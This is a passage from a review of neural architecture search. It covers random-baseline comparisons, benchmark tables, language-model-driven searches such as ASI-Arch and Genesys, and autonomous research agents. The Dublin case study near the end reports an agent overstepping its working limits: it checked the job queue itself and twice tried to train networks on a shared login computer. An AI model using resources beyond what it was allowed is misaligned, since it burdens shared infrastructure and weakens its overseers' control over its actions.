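Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a random baseline that was easier to beat. They ran each search method ten times with different seeds and trained the design that each run chose. For comparison, they trained ten random designs in the same way, without picking the best of them. Besides ENAS and DARTS, they tested NAO, which trains a model to predict how well a design will perform.

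| Method | Penn Treebank validation perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79% ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62% ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86% ± 0.17 |
| One random design | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44% ± 0.19 |

On text, neither ENAS nor DARTS differed significantly from a random pick, and NAO was significantly worse. The ten random cells averaged 60, far from the 81.2 of Pham and colleagues' single draw, though the two groups trained their cells differently. On images, all three searches beat random choice by less than half a point. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the searches significantly outperforms random sampling, but in their own tests ENAS and NAO did significantly better on CIFAR-10. A fairer reading is that those two searches had a real but very small advantage on images.

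Yang and colleagues widened the test to eight methods and five image collections. For each method on each collection, they trained eight searched designs and eight random ones with the same recipe, and computed the relative improvement, 100 × (A<sub>search</sub> − A<sub>random</sub>) / A<sub>random</sub>, where A is average accuracy. The random designs had higher average accuracy in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Relative improvement ranged from −3.44% for ENAS on CIFAR-100 to +2.87% for a DARTS variant on the same images, and only one method, another DARTS variant, beat random choice on all five collections. The researchers included only methods that could search CIFAR-10 in under four GPU-days, and six of the eight used weight sharing, so the results are weak evidence about expensive searches such as AmoebaNet's.

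### Why random choice does well

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. The designs averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%. A search that always found the best of the 214 would beat a random pick by about half a point on average.

That is not much more than the noise from random seeds. When the researchers trained 32 designs twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. The two runs put only about three quarters of all pairs of designs in the same order. Changing the number of stacked cells moved some designs 18 places in the ranking of 32, which is a problem for DARTS because it searches with 8 cells and builds the final network with 20.

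The space is this uniform because people filled it with parts that already worked, as they had for NASNet. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) likewise notes that random search draws from spaces already known to yield good designs.

If one design in twenty is good enough, 24 random picks have a 71% chance of including at least one, and 60 picks have a 95% chance. The odds are the same whether the space holds a thousand designs or 10<sup>18</sup>. The odds fall sharply only when good designs are rare, as they were in AutoML-Zero.

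### What a complete table of designs showed

A poor result in these tests could mean that the space holds no much better designs, or that it does and the search fails to find them. Telling these apart requires knowing how good every design in the space is. NAS-Bench-101, Google Brain's table of about 423,000 small image networks, provides this for one space. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) lists its three operations as a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and max pooling. The paper also reports that Google's researchers trained each design three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through CIFAR-10. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) puts the total at over 5 million trained models.

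Yu and colleagues ran the weight-sharing searches on this space and found that they could not reach the top designs, so the space did hold something better. This was largely because of the shared weights. In the image space, the ranking of designs under shared weights had a rank correlation of only 0.195 with their true ranking, so the two rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In a space of 32 recurrent cells, each trained ten times, the correlation was −0.004. Without weight sharing, the search strategies beat random sampling on the image space by a significant margin.

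*To Share or Not To Share* (2020) also found the benefit of weight sharing inconsistent. Across the search spaces it covered, plain evolution was more reliable on average. Weight sharing, which had reduced the compute needed for search, had therefore also removed much of search's advantage over random choice.

Tables also let researchers simulate a search with little compute on an ordinary processor. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), which collects such tables, has the subtitle "NAS Evaluation is (Now) Surprisingly Easy", evidently a reply to Yang and colleagues. Li and Talwalkar had proposed scoring each search by how much more compute random search would need to match it, and a table makes this easy to estimate. *CARL* (2025), for example, reports needing a sixth as many designs as random search or regularized evolution on *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a later table of 15,625 designs tested on three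 image collections. These searches are better at finding the best small network in a fixed list, but that doesn't show that the best network is far better than the rest.

### The defenders' reply: phones and wider spaces

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) defended search methods in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* The team included Quoc Le and the first author of DARTS. They argued that the negative results came mostly from small datasets and sometimes from heavily restricted search spaces, and that a search may fail only because the method is hard to tune. They ran their own test on ImageNet, with a limit on the time a phone's processor could take for each image.

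Searches of this kind are called hardware-aware. An earlier reward for them was Q × (T/T<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>, where Q is accuracy, T is the running time, T<sub>0</sub> is the target and β is a negative number that sets the penalty for slowness. If the target is 84 milliseconds, a network with 76% accuracy that takes exactly that long scores 0.760. A network with 77% accuracy that takes 100 milliseconds scores 0.761 with β = −0.07 but 0.757 with β = −0.1, so the choice of β determines which network ranks higher. Bender and colleagues had to repeat their searches with different values of β to hit the target, which took seven times as much computation. Their method, TuNAS, uses a new reward that controls the running time directly.

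The TuNAS paper compared TuNAS with random search in three search spaces, allowing only random designs with a latency within one millisecond of the target. A single TuNAS search takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs. The table gives validation accuracy on ImageNet.

| Search space | Possible designs | Best earlier model | TuNAS | Best of 20 random | Best of 250 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
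| ProxylessNAS | 10<sup>21</sup> | 76.2% | 76.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10<sup>28</sup> | 76.2% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10<sup>43</sup> | 76.5% | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.9% |

TuNAS's lead over 20 random designs grows from 0.9 points to 2.5 as the space widens, and even 250 random designs, which take roughly ten times as much compute as the search, don't close the gap. This is good evidence that a carefully built search beats chance in a wide space. But the lead grows mainly because random designs get worse: a single random design averaged 74.1% accuracy in the smallest space and 71.7% in the largest. TuNAS beat the best earlier models by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

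Searching the enlarged space did save human effort. In the original space, people had set the number of filters in each layer by copying the results of an earlier search that used more compute. TuNAS set these numbers automatically and still matched the earlier model.

### What counts as a machine's discovery

To credit a program with discovering a good design, researchers need to compare that design with random ones from the same search space. DARTS's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.24%, while the average random design in Yang and colleagues' sample reached 97.03% with the same kind of training. On that comparison, the search added about 21 correct pictures out of 10,000, and the rest of the accuracy came from the work of the people who built the search space and the training recipe.

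Random choice is too weak a baseline in an open search space. In Primer's space, for example, most random programs broke down within minutes, so beating them would prove little. Because Primer's search started from the Transformer, the matching baseline would make random small changes to the Transformer, using the same number of TPU-hours. Any gain over that baseline would come from the search strategy, and any gain over the original Transformer would come from the search as a whole.

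The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, more so as the number of attempts grows. This matters for systems such as ASI-Arch, whose language models ran 1,773 experiments. A discovery should still score well after retraining with new seeds, and running the entire search again should produce a design about as good.

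## Language models that propose architectures: ASI-Arch and its predecessors

An evolutionary search changes designs blindly, and in open search spaces most blind changes fail. A language model can make better guesses, because it has read a great deal of working network code and many papers about it. Since 2023 researchers have therefore kept the evolutionary loop but replaced the random mutation with a request to a language model:

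1. Store every tested design as a program, together with its scores.
2. Pick a good design as the parent and a few others as examples.
3. Give their code and scores to the model and ask it to write a better design.
4. Train the network that the new code describes and score it.
5. Add the result to the store and start again.

If the parent's activation function is max(x, 0), a random mutation might turn the 0 into an x. The resulting function, max(x, x), just returns its input, so the layer loses its nonlinearity. A language model is more likely to propose something like x · max(x, 0), which is the squared ReLU that Primer found. The drawback is that the model tends to propose ideas people have already published. This narrows the search in a similar way to a list of permitted operations, even though nobody has to write one.

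### Three early systems

David So, who had worked on the Evolved Transformer and Primer, and two colleagues used a language model to write code for new networks in *EvoPrompting* (2023). They trained each network and gave it a fitness score based on its accuracy and other properties. Zheng, Su and colleagues built a simpler system, GENIUS, in *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (2023). They used GPT-4 to suggest designs and refine them round by round on existing search benchmarks. Their aim was to show that a general-purpose model could help with little expert input, rather than to set records. One difficulty with such tests is that the model's training data may have included descriptions of a benchmark's best designs.

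Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same loop to programs of many kinds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model mutates the better programs in a population, using a scoring program that the user typically supplies. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its uses, among them scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up a matrix-multiplication kernel, a low-level routine that chips run constantly during training. Google DeepMind reported that the faster kernel cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1%. That speedup, which left the networks themselves unchanged, is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.01, or about three days of progress if efficiency triples each year.

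Kernels suit this kind of search because a computer can check in seconds whether a routine is correct and how fast it runs. Scoring an architecture takes hours of training, and the score is noisy.

### How ASI-Arch works

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, applied the loop to architectures on a larger scale. They called their system, ASI-Arch, the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compared its designs to Move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

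ASI-Arch searches for linear attention layers. Its starting point is DeltaNet, a human design that stores links between keys and values in a table M of fixed size. For each new word with key k and value v, it updates the table by the rule

M ← M + β(v − Mk)k<sup>T</sup>

Mk is the table's current value for that key, and β sets the size of the correction. If the current value is 6, the new value is 10 and β is 0.5, the stored value becomes 8 (for a key of length 1). Older forms of linear attention simply add the new value, giving 16. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also learns when to forget stored values.

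Language models fill three roles in the system:

- **Researcher.** It writes a new layer as code, with a short explanation of why it should help. Another model compares the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-copies.
- **Engineer.** It trains the network, repairs code that crashes and stops runs that are far too slow.
- **Analyst.** It compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes notes on which change probably made the difference.

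The system keeps a database of every experiment, with code, scores and notes, and a collection of ideas that a language model extracted from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. For each new design, it draws a parent from the ten best designs so far and four examples from those ranked 11th to 50th.

The score that decides this ranking is

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + judge's mark]

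The function σ converts any improvement to a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no change. The judge is another language model, which scores qualities such as novelty and simplicity, and its opinion can outweigh the measurements. Suppose design A only equals DeltaNet on loss and tests, earning 0.5 on each, but the judge gives it 0.9. Design B earns 0.6 on both measurements and 0.5 from the judge. A then ranks higher, with an overall score of 0.63 to B's 0.57. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, explains that σ makes the measured scores more alike in later rounds, which leaves more of the ranking to the judge, as the group intended.

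Each stage of testing uses fewer and larger networks than the one before. Training text is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Stage | Weights | Training text | Designs trained | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 400 | 106 |
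| Final test | 340 million | 15 billion tokens | 5 | |

The two early stages took about 10,000 GPU-hours each. The total of 20,000 is less than half of what NASNet's search used in 2017, although chips had improved a great deal since then. The revised paper and the follow-up report 105 designs instead of 106, possibly because the revised list omits SpectralContextMixer, whose small version had a much higher loss than DeltaNet.

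### How large the gain was

The researchers call the 105 designs state of the art, meaning that they beat earlier linear attention designs. None of the comparison tables includes an ordinary Transformer with full attention, so the results can't show whether ASI-Arch found anything better than the architecture that most large language models use.

The follow-up paper's final evaluation covers the same five designs at 1.3 billion weights. The table below gives average accuracy on eight tests the search had used for scoring, six it had not used, and all fourteen.

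| Network | Tests used in the search | Held-out tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
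| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best searched design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beat it by 0.34, so Xu and colleagues claim nearly three times the gain of the best human design. That ratio is large partly because Mamba2's gain was so small. In the first paper's final test, at 340 million weights, the best searched design beat DeltaNet by 1.97 points and Mamba2 beat it by 1.30, a ratio of only 1.5. The lead over Mamba2 was steadier, at 0.67 points in the smaller test and 0.63 in the larger one.

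Most of FusionGatedFIRNet's gain over DeltaNet comes from the tests that the search used, where it leads by 1.52 points. On the held-out tests, it leads by 0.25 points.

Comparing DeltaNet at the two sizes gives a rough compute-equivalent gain. Its average on the eight search tests rose from 46.54 at the smaller size to 55.76 at the larger. The increase in compute is uncertain because Xu and colleagues report 100 billion training tokens for the larger networks, while the revised ASI-Arch paper reports 15 billion, from a text sample whose name contains "100BT". An unrelated group, Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, trained a Gated DeltaNet of this size on 100 billion tokens and measured a perplexity of 16.3 on Wikipedia text. That is close to the 16.8 in Xu and colleagues' table, so 100 billion is probably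 right.

The larger DeltaNet then took about 25 times as much compute as the smaller one. Linear interpolation between their two scores puts FusionGatedFIRNet's lead at a factor of about 1.7 in compute over DeltaNet (about six months of ordinary progress) and 1.3 over Mamba2 (about three months). These figures favour the search, because they come from the tests it optimised for and assume that the new layer needs no more arithmetic than the old one. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't write low-level chip code, so its designs may run more slowly than well-engineered human ones.

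### The best of 1,773

A search will have a top-scoring design even if no design is better than the others. Suppose that all 1,773 designs have the same true score q, and that each measured score is q plus random noise with standard deviation s. The chance that all N scores stay below q + zs is Φ(z)<sup>N</sup>, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score does. For N = 1,773, this chance is one half at z = 3.36, and the highest score is on average 3.4 standard deviations above q.

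| Number of equally good designs | Average lead of the best score over the true value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 63 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 3.0 |
| 1,773 | 3.4 |

In the exploration stage, the program scored each network on only 500 questions per test. A network that gets 36% right, as DeltaNet did at this size, has a sampling error of about 2.1 points on one such test and 0.8 points on the average of seven. Among 1,773 equally good designs, the top scorer could then look 2.8 points better than it is by chance. The effect is smaller if the program used the same questions for every design, because the designs then shared part of the error. Random differences between training runs increase it.

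The revised paper gives scores at both sizes for 100 designs, and the correlation between the two test scores is −0.06, so the small test score did not help predict the larger one. HyenaMAFR, for example, did best at 20 million weights, scoring 40.69 against an average of 37.68, but at 340 million weights it scored 43.38, slightly below the average of 43.45. Loss was more informative. The 20 designs with the lowest loss at the small size had an average loss of 3.42 at the larger size, and the 20 with the highest averaged 3.45. All 100 had survived the verification stage, which removes the worst designs and weakens any correlation, so the small tests were probably better at rejecting bad designs than at ranking good ones.

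The later stages correct much of the bias. Retraining a design from scratch at a larger size gives it a new score with new noise, so luck in the first score doesn't carry over. Some of the 400 designs will also have been lucky in the verification stage, so choosing its winners introduces a new bias, but the final test removes most of that too. The remaining bias comes from picking the best of five designs. Zhao and colleagues, who tested Transformer variants at 1.2 billion weights, found that test averages varied by about 0.2 points between seeds. With noise of that size, the best of five equally good designs would look about 0.23 points better than it is, which is much less than the reported 0.97.

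Averaging the five designs avoids the problem, and the average beats DeltaNet by 0.56 points and Mamba2 by 0.22. The search seems to have found designs slightly better than DeltaNet. But their advantage over Mamba2 is about as large as the noise in a single training run, and the table comes with no repeated runs of these final networks.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the number of state-of-the-art designs against GPU-hours, found a nearly straight line, and called it the first scaling law for scientific discovery. Any search in which a steady share of attempts passes a fixed threshold would produce such a line, so it doesn't show that the best design keeps improving as compute grows. In the revised paper they reran the loop twice for 120 designs each, and the best fitness scores differed by only 3.4%. This suggests that the loop is repeatable, but the score includes the judge's subjective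 rating, and the reruns did not extend to the larger networks.

### What people had decided in advance

Liu and colleagues contrast ASI-Arch with earlier searches, which could only explore spaces defined by people. ASI-Arch had more freedom than NASNet's controller, but it changed only one layer of a network that people had otherwise fixed. The instructions printed in the revised paper require the model to keep the network's width and number of attention heads, leave the layer's inputs and outputs unchanged, and avoid full attention. ASI-Arch therefore could not have proposed a Transformer.

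The designs also resemble earlier work. The five finalists add paths beside DeltaNet's table, such as convolutions over nearby words and a plain copy of the input, and learn how much to use each. Primer had also combined convolution with attention. The finalists differ mainly in how they set the mixture. FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, replaces the softmax, in which one path can gain only if another loses, with a separate gate for each path. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of the ideas in all 1,773 designs to the papers in the system's memory and 38.2% to its own earlier experiments. The other 10.1% were new. Among the 105 successful designs, 6.6% of the ideas were new.

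One safeguard could have made the system reject a big discovery. A bug that gives a network access to the next word produces a suspiciously low loss, so the system discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At the small size, the cutoff was about 4.12, compared with DeltaNet's 4.57. On the loss curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to Transformers, that drop corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, although they used different text and networks. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the Transformer's gain over its predecessors was 7.2, so a design that improved on DeltaNet by as much would have been close to the cutoff, and the system might have discarded it as a bug.

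The revised paper includes variants of three other recurrent designs, and the results suggest that such changes help weaker designs more. The variant of GLA, the weakest of the three, gained 2.05 points, while the variants of Mamba2 and HGRN2 gained 0.35 and 0.14.

Xu and colleagues also applied their system to other parts of AI development, at least one of which looks more promising than architecture. A network with 3 billion weights, trained on text cleaned by rules the system designed, scored an average of 3.96 points higher across 18 tests. The architectures were evaluated on different tests, so the gains are not directly comparable, but the result fits Patel and Han's finding that recent progress owes more to data than to model recipes.

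### Genesys: a Transformer among the rivals

A system called Genesys did include a Transformer in its comparisons. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) used it to ask whether language models could discover a design that improves on the standard Transformer. They gave their agents a library of 297 papers and let them write any block of code that passed automatic checks, such as a check that the block does not use later words to predict earlier ones.

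Genesys splits each block's code into a tree of units, so a model can rewrite one unit at a time or combine units from two designs. This raised the share of attempts that produced a valid design by about 86 percentage points compared with asking the model for a whole design. The system produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights, with fewer designs at each larger size.

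The best designs did better than comparable Transformer and Mamba2 networks on six of nine common tests, which is weak evidence of an improvement. If a new network were only as good as its rival and each test were a coin flip, it would still win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. Picking the best of a thousand designs makes such a result even more likely. The Transformer in the comparison was also GPT-2, a 2019 design that lacks the later improvements Narang and colleagues found useful.

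Cheng and colleagues define a design's fitness as its average performance over all tests and model sizes. Averaging over sizes reduces noise, but it penalizes a design whose advantage depends on size, such as one that is worse than its rivals at 14 million weights but better at 350 million.

### Does the model find the design, or does the search?

In ASI-Arch and Genesys the language model both invents designs and decides where to look next. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, separated the two. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

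1. A language model proposes up to eight networks at a time, sees their scores and proposes more, up to 160 in total. The best one becomes the seed.
2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. This can give about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations.
3. Regularized evolution, the method behind AmoebaNet, searches those combinations, again with up to 160 trials.

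AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 small tasks, such as recognising images, reading heart signals and predicting the outcomes of chess games. The language model's seed designs alone beat the best published result on 10, so most of the success came from its proposals.

The proposals improved quickly, then stalled. To test whether search could go further, the researchers let the model continue until its validation score stopped improving, then compared using another 160 trials for more proposals with using them for evolution in the slots. Evolution did better for several combinations of task and model. Jeong and colleagues explain that evolution systematically tests how parts work together, whereas each proposal is close to a fresh guess.

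Repeating the whole procedure with ten seeds on six tasks gave more modest results than the single runs. The table shows average test error in per cent, except for Darcy Flow, a physics problem, where it is in thousandths. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this consistent if the search had no effect.

| Task | Model's best proposal | After the search | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
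| Chesseract | 36.59 | 34.59 | 0.005 |
| Spherical | 47.42 | 45.21 | 0.014 |
| CIFARTile | 10.34 | 9.09 | 0.042 |
| NinaPro | 8.10 | 8.21 | 0.633 |
| Darcy Flow | 5.73 | 6.57 | 0.839 |
| Language | 1.64 | 2.10 | 0.862 |

The search helped on three tasks and made the average slightly worse on the other three. Only the result for Chesseract, the chess task, remains significant after the strictest correction for six comparisons. On Spherical, the single run in the main results showed an improvement of 6.4 points, almost three times the average improvement over ten seeds.

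The researchers also ruled out the training recipe as the main cause. They took the first network the model proposed for each task and used 160 trials to improve only its training recipe. On CIFARTile this lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while changing the architecture as well lowered it to 11.2%. Architecture mattered more than the recipe on five of the six tasks.

Random search in the slots did about as well as evolution, each winning on three tasks. Random search did far worse in a large space that people had designed, where its error on CIFARTile was 69.1% after 1,000 trials, compared with 11.3% after 160 trials in the slots. The language model therefore helped mainly by producing a good starting design and a small space full of good alternatives, as human experts had done for NASNet. Weaker models could still propose good starting designs but sometimes failed to build a usable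 space.

All the tasks were small enough to run on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and none involved training a language model, so the division of labour may not hold at larger scale.

### A later search at equal compute

A 2026 search by Liu, An and colleagues fixed several weaknesses of ASI-Arch. It was also limited to linear attention, but it started from a much newer human design, Gated DeltaNet-2. It gave every candidate the same amount of training compute, so designs that needed more compute per token trained on less text. Each training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as with the starting design. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with notes on a different scientific field, took turns proposing changes. In 80 rounds they produced 63 networks with 150 million weights each.

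The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, keeps a single row of numbers alongside Gated DeltaNet-2's table. The row supplies the same information to every query. When the network makes an error, it corrects the row first and uses the table only for the error that remains. The researchers traced the idea through four of the agents, one of which built on a published design with a similar extra term.

Its advantage shrank with each stricter test. During the search, its score on finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 28.9% to 50.0%, measured with a quick substitute for the full task. On the full task at the same size, the score rose from 25.8% to 29.8%. At 1.3 billion weights, it rose from 66.9% to 67.3%.

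At that size the new design still beat all three human-designed rivals in every category. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, against 16.05 for Gated DeltaNet-2. A rough calculation from Gated DeltaNet-2's results at the two sizes puts the compute-equivalent gain at about 1.1, or a little over a month of ordinary progress. The true factor may be somewhat higher, because loss usually falls more slowly at larger budgets. The main comparisons again include no network with full attention.

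## AI agents that run architecture research by themselves

In ASI-Arch, researchers wrote the search loop and language models carried out some of its steps. A program picked the parent design, computed the fitness score and saved the result. An agent runs the loop itself. It reads the training code, decides which change to test next, edits the files, starts the training run, studies the loss curves and decides what to do with the result. In every case below, people still set the overall problem, but the agent chooses the smaller questions.

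AI agents widen the search because they can try anything they can write as code. But their results are harder to interpret, because an agent allowed to edit the whole training script can lower the loss by finding a better learning rate, without improving the architecture. Wrong conclusions also do more harm, since the agent may never retest an idea that it rejects by mistake on the first day.

### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

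Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, gave agents two jobs. The first, called AIRA-Compose, was for 11 agents to assemble networks from basic building blocks within 24 hours. The agents tested candidates with only millions of weights, and the best designs were then scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. The 14 resulting architectures were AIRAformers, which are Transformers, and AIRAhybrids, which combine Transformer and Mamba layers.

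| Searched design | Rival | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AIRAformer-D | Llama 3.2 | 2.4% in accuracy |
| AIRAhybrid-D | Llama 3.2 | 3.8% in accuracy |
| AIRAformer-C | Llama 3.2 | scales 54% faster |
| AIRAformer-C | Composer's best Transformer | scales 71% faster |
| AIRAhybrid-C | Nemotron-2 | scales 23% faster |
| AIRAhybrid-C | Composer's best hybrid | scales 37% faster |

Llama 3.2 is a Transformer that Meta released in 2024, Nemotron-2 is a hybrid from NVIDIA, and Composer is an earlier automated search. Llama 3.2 is a much stronger baseline than the 2019 design that Genesys had to beat, and ASI-Arch's comparison tables included no ordinary Transformer. Pepe and colleagues report that their designs consistently beat Llama 3.2 at 1 billion weights, so the choices that agents made on tiny networks held up at a far larger size.

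The accuracy gains are hard to convert into compute without a curve for the same model at several budgets. The scaling figures need even more care. If "54% faster" means that the exponent in the loss curve is 54% larger, the claim is extraordinary, because the Transformer's exponent in the fits by Gundlach and colleagues was only 39% larger than the LSTM's. The models ranged from 350 million to 3 billion weights, less than a factor of ten, and a small error in an exponent fitted over that range becomes a large error at frontier budgets. The most accurate designs were also not the ones that scaled best.

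The second job, AIRA-Design, gave the agents more freedom to invent. Twenty agents wrote new attention mechanisms for Long Range Arena, a set of tests on very long inputs. Their designs were slightly worse than the best human results, coming within 2.3% on document matching and 2.6% on text classification. The agents also wrote training scripts for the Autoresearch benchmark, where they did better.

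### The Autoresearch benchmark

Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch in 2026. It gives an AI agent a one-file script that trains a small Transformer on a single GPU, and the agent has to lower the final validation loss. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lists the rules. The agent may change the network's shape, the attention pattern, the starting weights, the optimiser's settings, the batch size and the training loop, but not the data preparation or the scoring code. Each run lasts 300 seconds, and a run that crashes, runs out of memory or fails to print a score counts as a failure.

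The score is in bits per byte. A byte can take 256 values, so a network that guesses blindly scores 8. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a greedy search, which builds on the best result so far, reached 0.968, lower than any published score at the time. This means the network gives the correct next byte a typical probability of 2<sup>−0.968</sup>, or about 51%.

The five-minute limit makes Autoresearch quick and easy to score, which suits agents, but it's a poor test of architecture. A chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do at most 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> in five minutes, little more than a hundredth of what the large Transformer of 2017 used. A design whose advantage grows with scale could easily do worse than a rival in so small a run. The same script also reaches a lower loss on a faster chip, so scores are comparable only on the same hardware. And because the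 agent may change the training recipe along with the network, a record score doesn't show which of them improved.

### One agent, ten weeks and about 100 experiments

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a case study from University College Dublin, followed a single agent for much longer as it tried to improve an unusual image Transformer. Ordinary image Transformers use attention to compare positions in the picture. This one could use attention only to compare channels, each of which maps where one feature appears in the picture, and it relied on convolutions to mix positions. The researchers picked the problem partly because the agent would have seen few recipes for it.

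The agent worked in a fixed cycle:

1. Read the log of all earlier experiments.
2. Propose one change and write down the reason for it.
3. Edit the code or settings and check the number of weights.
4. Submit one training job and stop until it ends.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of the best design so far, the champion.
6. If it is higher, keep the change as the new champion. Otherwise undo it.

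The programme took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, and included about 130 substantial training runs. The median run lasted two and a half hours and the longest took six days.

| Phase | Images | Changes kept | Accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 15 of 42 | 69.67% → 95.10% |
| 1b, with access to papers | CIFAR-10 | 8 of 21 | 95.10% → 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | about a third of 32 | 81.34% → 83.37% |
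| 3 | ImageNet | 2 of 18 | 77.65% → 77.91% |

The agent's first change produced 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained on CIFAR-10, or 79.5% of the gain. It added a small fully connected network after each attention step, which every layer of the 2017 Transformer already has. The experiment log records this change as a new value for an existing setting, so people had already written the code and left it switched off in the starting design. The starting network was also smaller, with 1.72 million weights against 5.99 million for the champion at the end of phase 1. Most of the total gain therefore came from completing a weak and much smaller baseline.

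Progress then slowed, and in the last 29 experiments of phase 1, six changes together raised accuracy by only one point. Turning off Mixup and CutMix, which blend training pictures together, accounted for 0.68 of that. The final four changes added 0.18 points in total, and one of them improved the result by a single picture in 10,000. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on the same images with new random seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. If this network varies as much, the best of 20 useless changes would appear to add about 0.2 points by luck. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with several seeds.

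Some of what the agent learned on the small images did not hold for the larger ones. On CIFAR-100, turning a mild Mixup back on raised the score by 0.77 points. Randomly skipping parts of the network during training had hurt results on CIFAR-10, but removing it on CIFAR-100 lowered the score by 0.60 points. The agent carried its old settings over and retested them only after people told it to.

The ImageNet result fell short of the state of the art, as the researchers acknowledge. The phase's starting design reached 79.00% after 300 passes through the data, while the medium NASNet had reached 80.8% in 2017, though possibly with more operations per image. The best change added a lower-compute form of attention from a published design called Linformer. It raised accuracy by 0.26 points but added 20% more weights, so it isn't clear that the agent improved the network at equal compute. The researchers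 did not train the new best design fully, which would have taken another week of GPU time.

### Why the keep-or-discard rule is hill-climbing

The agent tries one changed design at a time, keeps it if accuracy improves, and otherwise returns to the previous design. This process leads to a design that is better than its close variants, but very different designs may be more accurate.

Suppose the champion scores 95.0%. Change A alone gives 94.7%, change B alone gives 94.8%, and the two together give 95.8%. The agent tests and undoes each change in turn, so it never trains the combination, although that would be a larger improvement than most of those it found. Real and colleagues had described the same trap for an evolutionary population of two. The agent's rule also lets a design with a lucky score remain champion, a problem that regularized evolution avoids by removing the oldest design.

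Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that their rule caused most of the agent's caution, but they also saw habits that the rule didn't require. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed small changes for several rounds, even when it was free to try another bold one. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a few famous papers. Late in phase 3, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a completely different kind of operation, but each time it then proposed another variation on the Linformer layer.

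They suggest keeping several leading designs at once, reserving some experiments for long shots, letting the agent return to earlier designs, and retesting old findings whenever the scale changes. They haven't tested these proposals, and because they ran only one agent once, they can't separate the effect of the rule from chance.

### What people still did in Dublin

Safdar and Saadeldin recorded every intervention:

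- At the start, they wrote the brief, with the question, the constraints, the budget and the working cycle.
- During phase 1, they told the agent to stop after submitting a job, because it had been checking the queue itself.
- Before phase 1b, they gave it access to papers, let it change code, and required every idea to cite earlier work or admit that it had no source.
- Before phase 2, they raised the limit on weights, chose harder images and told it to retune the training recipe.
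- During phase 2, they pointed out the plateau and told it to put structural ideas ahead of settings.
- Also during phase 2, they made it read the whole log at the start of each session and keep a summary of its findings.
- Before phase 3, they demanded bold ideas, had it judge the novelty of each one, and listed five example directions.
- At the start of phase 3, they switched to ImageNet.
- After 18 experiments on ImageNet, they ended the programme.

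They also spent one or two hours a day during active phases watching for trouble. For example, the agent twice tried to train a network on the cluster's shared login computer.

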